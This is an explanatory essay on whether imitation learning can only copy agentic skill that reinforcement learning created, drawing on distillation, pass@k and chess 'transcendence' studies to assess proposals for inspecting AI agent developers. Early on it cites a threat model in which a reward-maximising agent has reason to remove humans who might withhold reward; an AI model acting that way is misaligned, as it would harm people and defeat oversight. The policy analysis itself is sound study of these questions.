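# Whether imitation can only copy agentic skill that reinforcement learning created elsewhere

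## The argument that imitation only spreads agentic skill

Agentic skill is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions, using tools and recovering from errors. A language model starts out as a program for predicting text. It has some agentic skill if it can respond to the request "fix this bug" by opening the right files, running the tests and making changes until the program works. Developers train models to do this in two main ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. In imitation, the model (the student) learns to predict what a demonstrator (the teacher) did, with no reward for outcomes. The teacher can be a person or another AI agent.

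The distinction matters in practice because several proposals for governing AI would restrict agents but not most other AI systems. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposed barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. It named RL agents as a particular risk, since a system built to maximise reward has a reason to get humans out of the way if they might withhold the reward. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that could replace people, instead draws the line by a system's properties. It would keep controllable AI tools legal and prohibit systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once.

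If a government adopted a rule of this kind, its inspectors would naturally look for agentic RL, because it leaves a lot of evidence. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, describes the usual set-up, in which the model takes actions such as tool calls in a working environment, observes the results, and learns from rewards for the whole task or for steps along the way. This requires environments, scoring code and a great deal of computing. A developer with recordings of an existing agent's runs can skip all of that and fine-tune an ordinary model on them. The fine-tuning uses the same text-prediction training as a harmless tool, but it may still produce an agent.

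Outsiders can collect such records on a large scale. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article on the accusation, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and targeted agentic coding and tool use, while Moonshot's 3.4 million included material for computer-use agents. These figures come from Anthropic. The accused developers also run RL themselves, so the episode doesn't show how far anyone could get on those outputs alone.

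One view is that this loophole is smaller than it looks because imitation can spread existing agentic skill but cannot add to it. If so, inspectors could concentrate on the few developers whose agents are worth copying. Whether this is right depends on what each training method does.

### One bug, several ways to learn from it

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent repairing a program that stopped working because a new release of an outside library dropped a function the program used. The agent runs the tests and traces the failure to the missing function. It swaps in the apparent replacement everywhere, and the test for that function passes, but the full set of tests shows that the change broke something else. The agent undoes the change, writes a small wrapper that supports the new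 release while preserving the old behaviour, and reruns the tests, which all pass. The full record of the agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results is called a trajectory.

The usual way to imitate a trajectory is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training of a pretrained model on chosen examples by next-token prediction (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At each step the training process gives the student the history so far and raises the probability of what the teacher did next. In symbols, it minimises

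loss = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ)

where hₜ is the history up to step t, aₜ is the teacher's action, and p is the probability that the student assigns to it. The test results are part of the history and the student never has to predict them: *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the standard recipe as computing the loss on the teacher's tokens only and masking out the observations. Nothing in this formula records whether the repair worked. The sweeping change, which was a mistake, counts for as much as the wrapper that fixed the bug, unless the developer chooses to weight the steps differently. Nor does imitation have to wait for a separate fine-tuning stage. Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, notes that developers have begun to put agent trajectories into pretraining itself, or into the "midtraining" that follows it.

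Distillation has two meanings. In the older, technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. Just after the failed test, the teacher might put 70% on undoing the change, 25% on patching further and 5% on something else, and the student would learn all three numbers. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call these "soft labels". They keep the term imitation learning for the case where the student sees only the action the teacher took, a "hard label". Today, distillation usually means training a student on text that a stronger model produced. Interconnects points out that outsiders who use a model through a commercial interface can only do this kind, because the interface does not expose the information needed to match probabilities. For an agent, distillation on text amounts to SFT on the stronger model's trajectories.

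In RL, the model would get the same broken program without a solution. It might make ten attempts, which the tests score, and training then makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely. If the model has a bad habit that no teacher had, the habit affects its scores, so the model can learn to drop it. Its skill isn't limited by a demonstrator's, because there is no demonstrator. However, generating the attempts takes most of the computing in RL, and according to Interconnects, the model has to generate them itself rather than use another model's output.

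Rejection sampling sits in between. A developer generates many attempts and trains only on those that pass a check. For example, the developer might run the teacher on the bug ten times, discard the seven runs that end with failing tests, and fine-tune the student on the other three. The trajectory with the sweeping change and the retreat would pass a check on the final result, but a stricter filter for runs without missteps would discard it. Luo and colleagues warn that selecting only clean successes can remove the examples of diagnosis and recovery. A developer can also filter the student's own attempts, in which case the check looks much like a reward.

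All this talk of attempts calls for a way to count them. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If an agent fixes a given bug with probability 0.2 on each independent try, its expected pass@1 on that bug is 20%, and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at a large k measures coverage, meaning what the system can do at all, however rarely. (A measure with a confusingly similar name, pass^k, counts a task only if all k attempts succeed. For this agent at k = 10 that is about one chance in ten million.)

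### From copying to inspection in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Agentic skill in machines first comes from RL.
2. An imitator cannot exceed its demonstrator.
3. So a developer that only imitates cannot pass the best existing agent.
4. So it is enough to inspect teacher-producing developers, those whose training creates agents good enough for others to imitate.

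A student model's teacher may itself be a student, and so may that teacher's teacher. But if imitation can only copy agentic skill that RL created, someone further up the chain ran RL, and inspectors could have found that run. According to Wolfe, most research on training agents does at least concern post-training, and RL in particular.

The claim that an imitator cannot exceed its demonstrator is close to the textbook view. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitation learner is by design not generally meant to outperform the expert, because its objective is to replicate behaviour and not to discover better strategies. They allow exceptions for methods that add a mechanism for improving on the expert. The SFT loss makes this precise. Averaged over the teacher's behaviour, it is the sum of the teacher's own unpredictability, which the student cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler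 divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, which is zero when the two agree. A perfect student therefore acts exactly as the teacher does, mistakes included, and nothing in the loss trains it to do better.

Michael Cohen, a proponent of the ban on long-term planning agents, has applied a version of this argument to policy. In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy's podcast, he suggested that regulators could "give a pass to systems that are basically like pure human imitations". He reasoned that predicting a human writer very precisely might take more thinking than any human could do, but the imitator would use all of it to produce text about as competent as the human's. Cohen granted that somebody might retrain such a model towards another objective and make the extra capability usable, and he was unsure how easy that would be. Because his demonstrators are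 people, the limit stays at a human level. The demonstrators in the four-step argument can be RL-trained agents, so the limit rises as RL produces more skilled agents.

The step about the best existing agent concerns the frontier, which is the best performance of any existing system on a kind of task. If no student beats its teacher and no teacher is better than the frontier, imitation alone can at most bring a developer level with the frontier. A similar picture is already common in discussions of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" with closed ones. The comparison is loose, because plenty of open developers do their own RL and the gap has other causes, including money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times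 more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, combined.

Differences of that size also make the conclusion about inspection attractive. Few organisations can afford to produce teachers, but many can fine-tune. If copies never surpass their teachers, keeping the teachers below some level of capability keeps every copy below it too. This would limit how capable the most capable agent can be, but not how many people end up with an agent of that level.

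Other regulatory proposals don't rely on the argument. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty on AI counts pretraining, fine-tuning and RL as training runs, and *Article IV* exempts any run below 10²² FLOP (single arithmetic operations) from oversight. Imitation runs can fall above or below that limit. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model of 30 billion parameters on a billion tokens of trajectories takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the limit. Fine-tuning the same model on 150 billion tokens, the low end of Interconnects' guess at what MiniMax and Moonshot had collected between them, would take 2.7 × 10²² FLOP and come under oversight. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by their autonomous action sequences, regardless of how they learned to perform them.

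### Four things "the demonstrator's level" can mean

The claim that a student cannot exceed its demonstrator could refer to at least four limits. Suppose agents A and B each supply half of the trajectories in a student's training data, and the student and all the agents are tested on the same 100 bugs. With one attempt per bug, A fixes 50 and B fixes 40. With ten attempts each per bug, A and B together fix 70 of the bugs at least once. Agent C, the best agent anywhere, fixes 80 with one attempt per bug, but the student's developer has never seen its trajectories.

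| Ceiling | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The demonstrators' mean score, weighted by their share of the data | 45 bugs |
| Best demonstrator | The score of the best single demonstrator | 50 bugs |
| Coverage | Everything the demonstrators achieve on at least one attempt | 70 particular bugs |
| Frontier | The best score of any existing system | 80 bugs |

A perfect imitator reproduces A's and B's good and bad runs in their original proportions, so it scores their average, 45. A student that scores 48 has beaten the average but is still worse than A, which scores 50. To score above 50, a student has to outperform every one of its teachers, as some chess models have done after learning from human players' games.

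Coverage is a set of tasks, so a student's score may not show whether the student went beyond it. A student could fix 60 bugs, all of them among the 70 in the set, by fixing consistently what A and B fix only occasionally. Another student could fix only 48, fewer than A, but include one that neither teacher ever fixed. The set also grows with the number of attempts the teachers get, so a claim that a student went beyond it means little without that number.

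Unlike the other three ceilings, the frontier depends on agents that may have had no part in the training. When C exists, a student that scores 60 has outdone both its teachers but has not raised the frontier. Without C, A is the best existing agent and the frontier drops to 50, so the same student exceeds it while still inside its teachers' coverage. The argument for inspecting only developers that produce teachers rests mainly on this ceiling. It can hold however many students outdo mediocre teachers, but a student that outdoes the best agent would undermine it, because the most capable agent would then belong to a developer that nobody was inspecting.

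These comparisons are meaningful only if student and teacher get the same number of attempts and the same tools. Suppose a student fixes each of the 100 bugs with probability 0.2 per try. With one try per bug, as A had, it would fix about 20, compared with A's 50. With ten tries per bug, it would fix about 89 and appear better than A. Differences in tools can also mislead. Luo and colleagues treat competence as a property of the whole system under a fixed budget, including the harness, which is the surrounding program that feeds the model its context, carries out its tool calls and controls retries. A student whose harness reruns the tests and rolls back bad patches may beat a teacher without that help because of the harness, not the training. They recommend giving both agents the same tasks, starting conditions, permissions and budgets, and comparing results across a range of budgets where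 the two cannot run on the same one.

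## Whether reinforcement learning is where agentic skill begins

The argument starts from the claim that agentic skill originates in reinforcement learning (RL). If that is right, tracing a skilled agent back through its teachers will eventually lead to an RL run. Most of the evidence on what RL adds to a language model comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers, and researchers have only recently begun to run the same tests on agents. The best-known case for RL comes from DeepSeek, which used it to train a model to reason without first fine-tuning it on worked examples.

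### A model that learned without demonstrations

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. They gave it problems and asked it only to write out some reasoning before its final answer. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A program rewarded each solution for reaching the right answer and keeping to the format, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

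Training compares each solution with the others for the same problem. If solution i earns reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and correctness is all that counts. Each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

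After 10,400 rounds of this, DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, on a single attempt, up from 15.6% at the start. Its solutions also got longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether RL would work as well on a smaller model. They ran RL for over 10,000 steps on an open base model with 32 billion parameters, and compared it with a model of the same size fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's more polished successor. The RL-trained model solved 47.0% of the problems on AIME 2024, and the distilled model solved 72.6%. Imitation gave better results with less computation, as long as there was a stronger model to imitate. They concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing beyond human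 intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

The closing remark credits base models as much as RL, so this result seems to give only partial support to the four-step argument, in which RL creates the skill and imitation spreads it. The paper's appendix explains why base models matter. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't include these on purpose. According to Guo and colleagues, this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and RL could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. Their early attempts with two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, never produced a meaningful improvement on AIME.

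The researchers tried to rule out the possibility that the model had learned its reasoning from another model's output. They ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its score on AIME 2024 reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. So RL can produce this kind of reasoning in a model that was never trained on a reasoning model's output. The control doesn't rule out learning from human-written solutions, which a mathematics model's training data will include in large numbers.

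R1-Zero is also weak evidence about agents. Even the finished R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long.

### Counting what the base model could already do

A jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve about one time in six. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to try to tell these apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

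They took a base model and a version of it that someone had trained further with RL. They gave both models the same prompts and sampling settings, drew a large number of answers to every problem, and checked each answer automatically. For a problem with n sampled answers, of which c are correct, the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one correct one is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

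where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this over all the problems and plotting it against k gives one curve per model. The left end of the curve, at k = 1, shows reliability, and the right end shows coverage. If RL had taught the model to solve new problems, its curve should stay above the base model's all the way along.

Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened on every mathematics benchmark and in every model family they tried. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128. Programming and visual problems gave similar results. In one training run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to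 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

A model can become more accurate on single attempts and still solve fewer problems when given many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three questions. One model solves the first two with probability 0.9 each and the third with probability 0.003. The other solves each of the three with probability 0.5. On a single attempt, the first model averages 60% and the second 50%. With 256 attempts per question, the second model is practically certain to solve all three, while the first has only a 54% chance of solving the third, so its average is about 85%.

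RL tends to push models towards the first pattern, and the advantage formula shows why. Early in training, a hard problem usually produces only failures, so it has no influence on the update. The update comes from the easier problems in the same batch, and it can make the rare correct solution to the hard problem even rarer. Kim and colleagues saw this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The base model had solved 18 test problems between one and four times each in 256 attempts. After RL, 11 were still in that range and three had dropped to zero.

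The pass@k test gives a model many attempts at each problem, so the model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On programming problems, where a solution has to pass a set of tests, guessing is hardly possible, and the curves still crossed. RL might also merely make a model's output less varied, which hurts it when it gets many attempts. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls variety, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little but didn't close the gap.

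Scale is a more serious limitation. The models in the main experiments had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and their reinforcement learning mostly used modest public problem sets. DeepSeek-V3-Base is about twenty times larger than the biggest of them. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might give a different result.

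### Why distilled models come out ahead

One comparison in the same study counts against the view that RL creates skills and imitation only copies them. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with two models built on it, one trained by RL and the other distilled from DeepSeek-R1. As k increased, the RL-trained model's curve again fell below the base model's. The distilled model's curve stayed clearly above the base model's at every k, so imitation had extended the range of problems the model could solve, while RL had not.

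Their explanation is that RL can only work with what the model itself produces, while a teacher's solutions bring in reasoning from outside. Kim and colleagues tried to find out which part of those solutions does the work. They compared three models with 1.5 billion parameters:

- the base model
- DeepSeek's own distilled version of it, which had learned from the 800,000 samples
- a "reasoning-only" model, which they fine-tuned on a different teacher's correct solutions, using only problems that the base model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts

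The third, reasoning-only model was supposed to pick up the teacher's style of reasoning without learning any mathematics that the base model lacked. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's distilled model reached 70.0% at pass@256 and the base model 56.7%, and doubling the base model's attempts to 512 didn't raise its score. The reasoning-only model beat the base model at small k, but the base model caught up and overtook it as k grew. As with RL, performance fell on the hardest problems. Of the 18 problems that the base model had barely solved, the reasoning-only model's success rate dropped to zero on seven, compared with two for DeepSeek's distilled model.

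Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends coverage only when it brings new knowledge. The contrast is suggestive, but AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gap between 70.0% and 56.7% is four problems. Besides differing in knowledge, the two distilled models had different teachers, and the reasoning-only model learned from at most 30,000 solutions (up to four for each of 7,500 problems), a small fraction of what DeepSeek used.

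The distilled models gained coverage only relative to their own starting points, so these results don't show a student surpassing its teacher. If RL affected DeepSeek's large model the way it affected the smaller ones, R1 got most of its coverage from pretraining, and RL made the good solutions frequent enough to be worth copying. Much of what the students learned would then have come from pretraining.

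Kim and colleagues also found evidence that RL improved the model's solutions, even though it didn't extend the set of problems the model could solve. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy on new problems only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on correct solutions from its RL-trained version instead raised accuracy to 74.2%, about level with the RL-trained model's 74.8%. If RL had only made the base model's existing solutions more frequent, the two sets of solutions should have been about equally useful for training.

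### Starting from zero

The pass@k results leave open whether RL could create a skill under better conditions. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a case where the base model had as little head start as possible. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about building factories that sort robots, into a small new programming language, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0% at pass@128.

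Ordinary RL produced no improvement because every attempt failed, so every advantage was zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped at first, but progress soon stalled with fewer than 1% of programs passing all their tests. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model ended at 100%.

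If each of the 100 test puzzles got 128 attempts, the base model's score of 0% at pass@128 means it failed 12,800 times in a row. That puts its average success rate below about 0.023% with 95% confidence, though not necessarily at zero. A rise from there to 100% is hard to describe as making an existing skill more reliable, at least at the level of whole puzzles. The base model did have some of the parts, since it could already write programs that passed a few tests. Otherwise the partial credit would have had nothing to reward. In the wider experiments, RL-trained models coped well with harder versions of familiar problems and with new combinations of them, but poorly with problems that needed a different kind of solution.

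Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a small amount of imitation to overcome the zero-advantage problem. They sample 256 answers per problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solves. They then have a teacher write solutions to 20 problems near the edge of what the model can solve, and fine-tune the model on those solutions before running RL. After three rounds of this process, average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by 0.5 points.

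The title credits RL, but the method also uses a teacher, so the gain does not show what RL can do alone. It suggests that imitation gives the model its first success on a problem and RL then trains it to succeed regularly. Very few demonstrations may be enough for that first success.

### The same test on agents

Unlike a model solving a mathematics problem, an agent can find out something at one step that changes what it is able to do at the next. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", for example, an agent has to look up the film, read the director's name, and then search for that name. It can't do this with one search per attempt, however many attempts it makes.

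Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extended pass@k to pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction. They gave a search tool to a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, then trained one copy by SFT on 200 expert trajectories and another by RL on the same 200 questions. The results below show how many of 100 test questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search where the tool was available.

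| Type of question | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the RL-trained agent was slightly worse than the original on a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It moved ahead at around four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. This reverses the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extends what an agent can do when a task requires it to build on its own findings.

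The numbers are small, though. Of the 100 questions, the RL-trained agent solved five that the original agent did not, and missed one that the original agent solved. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing. The RL-trained agent solved nine questions that the SFT agent did not, and missed one that the SFT agent solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But this was a poor test of imitation, because Zhai and colleagues constructed the expert trajectories from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs contain the answer instead of recording a skilled agent. After SFT, the agent's 64 attempts at a question contained about 15 different sequences of searches on average, down from 40.

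RL also didn't teach the agent to carry out longer searches. Neither the original agent nor the RL-trained one benefited from more than two rounds. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as "reweighting", meaning that RL shifted the agent towards those of its existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. If the original agent missed a question in 64 attempts, it might still have solved it in 500.

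A second agent study, *OpenForgeRL* (2026), examined behaviour rather than coverage by comparing 100 trajectories from an agent after SFT with 100 from the same agent after further RL. The share of tool calls that went to a general-purpose command line fell from 22.6% to 13.9%, as the agent used more specialised tools. The agent also got better at checking its own work and at recovering after a failed command. But recovery, an important part of agentic skill, was still its weakest area after RL, and *OpenForgeRL* suggests that improving it further may take dedicated data or training methods.

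### Skill that begins with people

Even if RL can create agentic skill, the first step of the argument also requires that nothing else does. People are the clearest counterexample, because they can already pursue a goal over many steps, and a model can imitate them as easily as it can imitate another model.

OpenAI built WebGPT, an early language-model agent, in 2021 by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser. The model learned to search, follow links and collect quotations. The best version used no RL to train the browsing model. It produced many answers, and a second model trained on human preferences picked one. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

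Recorded play can serve the same purpose. For *Video PreTraining*, published in 2022, OpenAI paid contractors to play the video game Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while it recorded their key presses and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train a model that could infer a player's actions from video alone, applied that model to about 70,000 hours of online videos, and trained an agent to imitate the result. The agent learned to cut down trees, turn the logs into planks and make a crafting table, a sequence that takes a proficient player around 1,000 actions. RL from scratch made almost no progress on such tasks, but RL applied after imitation produced an agent that made a diamond pickaxe, one of the game's harder goals, in 2.5% of ten-minute games.

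In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues remotely operated ALOHA, a low-cost robot with two arms, while a computer recorded the movements. From about ten minutes of these demonstrations per task, and again without RL, the robot learned jobs such as slotting a battery into place, and succeeded 80% to 90% of the time.

These agents were much narrower than today's, and human demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect. But AI developers already buy them from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which pay specialists in fields like medicine and finance to work through tasks and write down their reasoning. The specialists may have learned their own skills by trial and error, so a kind of reinforcement learning may still have come first, but that doesn't help an inspector, who is looking for a training run.

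Pretraining is a less visible source of agentic skill. Human text is full of people making plans, following instructions and describing how they fixed something. The agent that Zhai and colleagues started with could solve 77 of the 100 dependent-search questions before they trained it, but its developer had already tuned it to follow instructions, so that score doesn't reflect pretraining alone. The contribution of human text is also getting harder to isolate. DeepSeek found other models' answers in ordinary web pages, and Wolfe notes that some developers now deliberately add agent trajectories to pretraining. A new base model with some agentic skill may have got it from people, from RL-trained agents, or from both.

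### Creating a skill and making it reliable

The evidence so far bears on two separate claims. The first is that RL created a skill, so the model can now do a task it couldn't do at all before. The second is that RL made an existing skill reliable, so the model now does most of the time what it could previously do only occasionally. The Manufactoria puzzles are the best case for the first claim, and most of the mathematics results support the second.

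For agents, a new capability is hard to distinguish from greater reliability at existing ones, because small error rates compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps, any mistake is fatal, and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Even with 256 attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of ever succeeding. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will finish about 37% of the time on a single attempt. On a pass@256 test, this would look like a new capability, although RL only made the agent better at steps it could already perform. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the effect is usually less extreme, but it may be part of the reason RL seems to create more new capabilities on multi-step tasks than on single answers.

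The first step would hold as stated if RL alone created agentic skill. It is too strong if RL mostly makes existing skill reliable, because the skill is then already present in pretrained models and in people, and RL is one of several ways to bring it out. A developer could instead buy more demonstrations or use rejection sampling. RL may still be what makes the best agents dependable enough to finish long tasks, and therefore worth imitating. This weaker claim concerns which method works best at present, and it does not guarantee that every chain of teachers leads back to an RL run, since some will end with recordings of paid specialists at work.

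## How a student can beat noisy teachers by averaging out their errors

The second step of the argument is that an imitator cannot exceed its demonstrator. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that this is true of a student that copies a group of demonstrators exactly, which can't score higher than the best of them. They also show that a student can score higher than the best single demonstrator in its training data, which they call transcendence, if it changes how it chooses among the answers it has learned. They trained chess models that did this.

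### Exact copying earns the average

Suppose there are k demonstrators. In a situation x, such as a chess position, demonstrator i chooses action y with probability fᵢ(y | x). Each training example comes from a random situation and a random demonstrator, with all k equally likely. A student that minimises the usual prediction loss on unlimited data of this kind ends up with the average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

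f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Let R(f) be the average reward that f earns over the test situations. To calculate it, one multiplies the reward for each action by the probability of that action and adds up the results. This is a linear calculation, so averaging the demonstrators' probabilities also averages their rewards:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The last part holds because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. The student does worse than the best demonstrator unless all of them are equally good. In the earlier example, the student that learned from agents scoring 50 and 40 scored 45.

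The proof depends on three assumptions. The first is that every demonstrator responds to each kind of situation as often as the others do. If one agent supplied most of the database trajectories because it was good at databases, the student would follow that agent more closely on database tasks and could end up better overall than any of its teachers. Zhang and colleagues leave that case to later work. The second assumption is that the student has unlimited data and can represent any pattern in it. The third is that the student acts on its learned probabilities without changing them. If it does change them, it can beat its best teacher even when the other two assumptions hold.

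### Lowering the temperature

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible output, and whoever runs the model decides how to choose among them, usually by setting a number called the temperature, τ. The sampling program raises every probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the outputs that were already likely, and near zero the program almost always picks the most likely one.

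If the demonstrators in a chess position play the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time, a student that copies them exactly will do the same. Sampling from the student at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.01 for each of the others, and then rescales them to sum to 1. The student now plays the best move with probability 0.16 / 0.22, or about 73%. If it always takes its top choice, it plays the best move every time.

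Now suppose the demonstrators still find the best move 40% of the time, but 50% of the time they all make the same blunder. The remaining 10% is spread evenly over five other moves. The table shows how often the student plays the best move in each case.

| Temperature | Mistakes spread over six moves | Same blunder half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copying) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
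| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| 0 (always the top choice) | 100% | 0% |

The demonstrators are equally good in both columns. Lowering the student's temperature removes their mistakes if they make different ones, but makes the student worse than the demonstrators if they share a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators, although an answer can win with less than half the votes. They prove that if always taking the top choice beats the best demonstrator, then so does sampling at any temperature below some positive value. The student can therefore keep some randomness and still benefit.

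They also prove that the vote works in two simple cases. In one, a single demonstrator knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. Suppose there are ten options and the demonstrator picks at random 80% of the time. The right answer then comes up 28% of the time (20% on purpose and 8% by luck) and each wrong answer 8% of the time, so a student that picks the most common answer is always right.

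In the other case, the teachers are specialists who are each always right in one area and guess everywhere else. Five specialists with equal areas and ten options per question produce the same percentages, 28% for the right answer and 8% for each wrong one. The student is again right every time, while each specialist is right 28% of the time. This depends on the specialists guessing at random outside their own areas. If four of them shared a misconception about the fifth one's subject, the student would give their wrong answer.

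### A 1500-rated student of 1000-rated players

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games from Lichess, an online chess server. They trained three models with 50 million parameters each, ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500, on games between players rated no higher than the number in the model's name. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, which lists the moves and ends with the result. They had no access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

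Lichess rates players with Glicko-2, a system that bases each player's rating on results against opponents of known strength. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% of the available points.

Zhang and colleagues first needed opponents with reliable ratings. They ran the chess engine Stockfish at three strength levels and had it play several hundred games on Lichess against bots already rated there. This put the three levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

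At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere in the paper, ChessFormer 1000's rating is nearer 1450. So ChessFormer 1000 was about 450 to 500 points better than the best players whose games it had learned from. It surpassed them only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. ChessFormer 1500 didn't surpass the best players it had learned from at any temperature.

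To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at low temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move it made, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each one.

| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 37.8% | 40.0% |
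| Move is Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Move is among Stockfish's top three | 44.0% | 54.3% |
| Move is among Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 66.9% |

A gain of about two percentage points per move can add up over a game, which had 38 moves on average. The gain was uneven and exceeded five points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low temperature helps by a relatively large amount in a few positions instead of a little in all of them. They suggest that a weak player may play reasonably well until making a serious mistake at an important moment. If different players make different mistakes at that moment, no single mistake gets many votes.

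Even at low temperature, the model missed Stockfish's top move 70% of the time. The vote mostly helped it avoid bad moves, and the model did not play like an expert.

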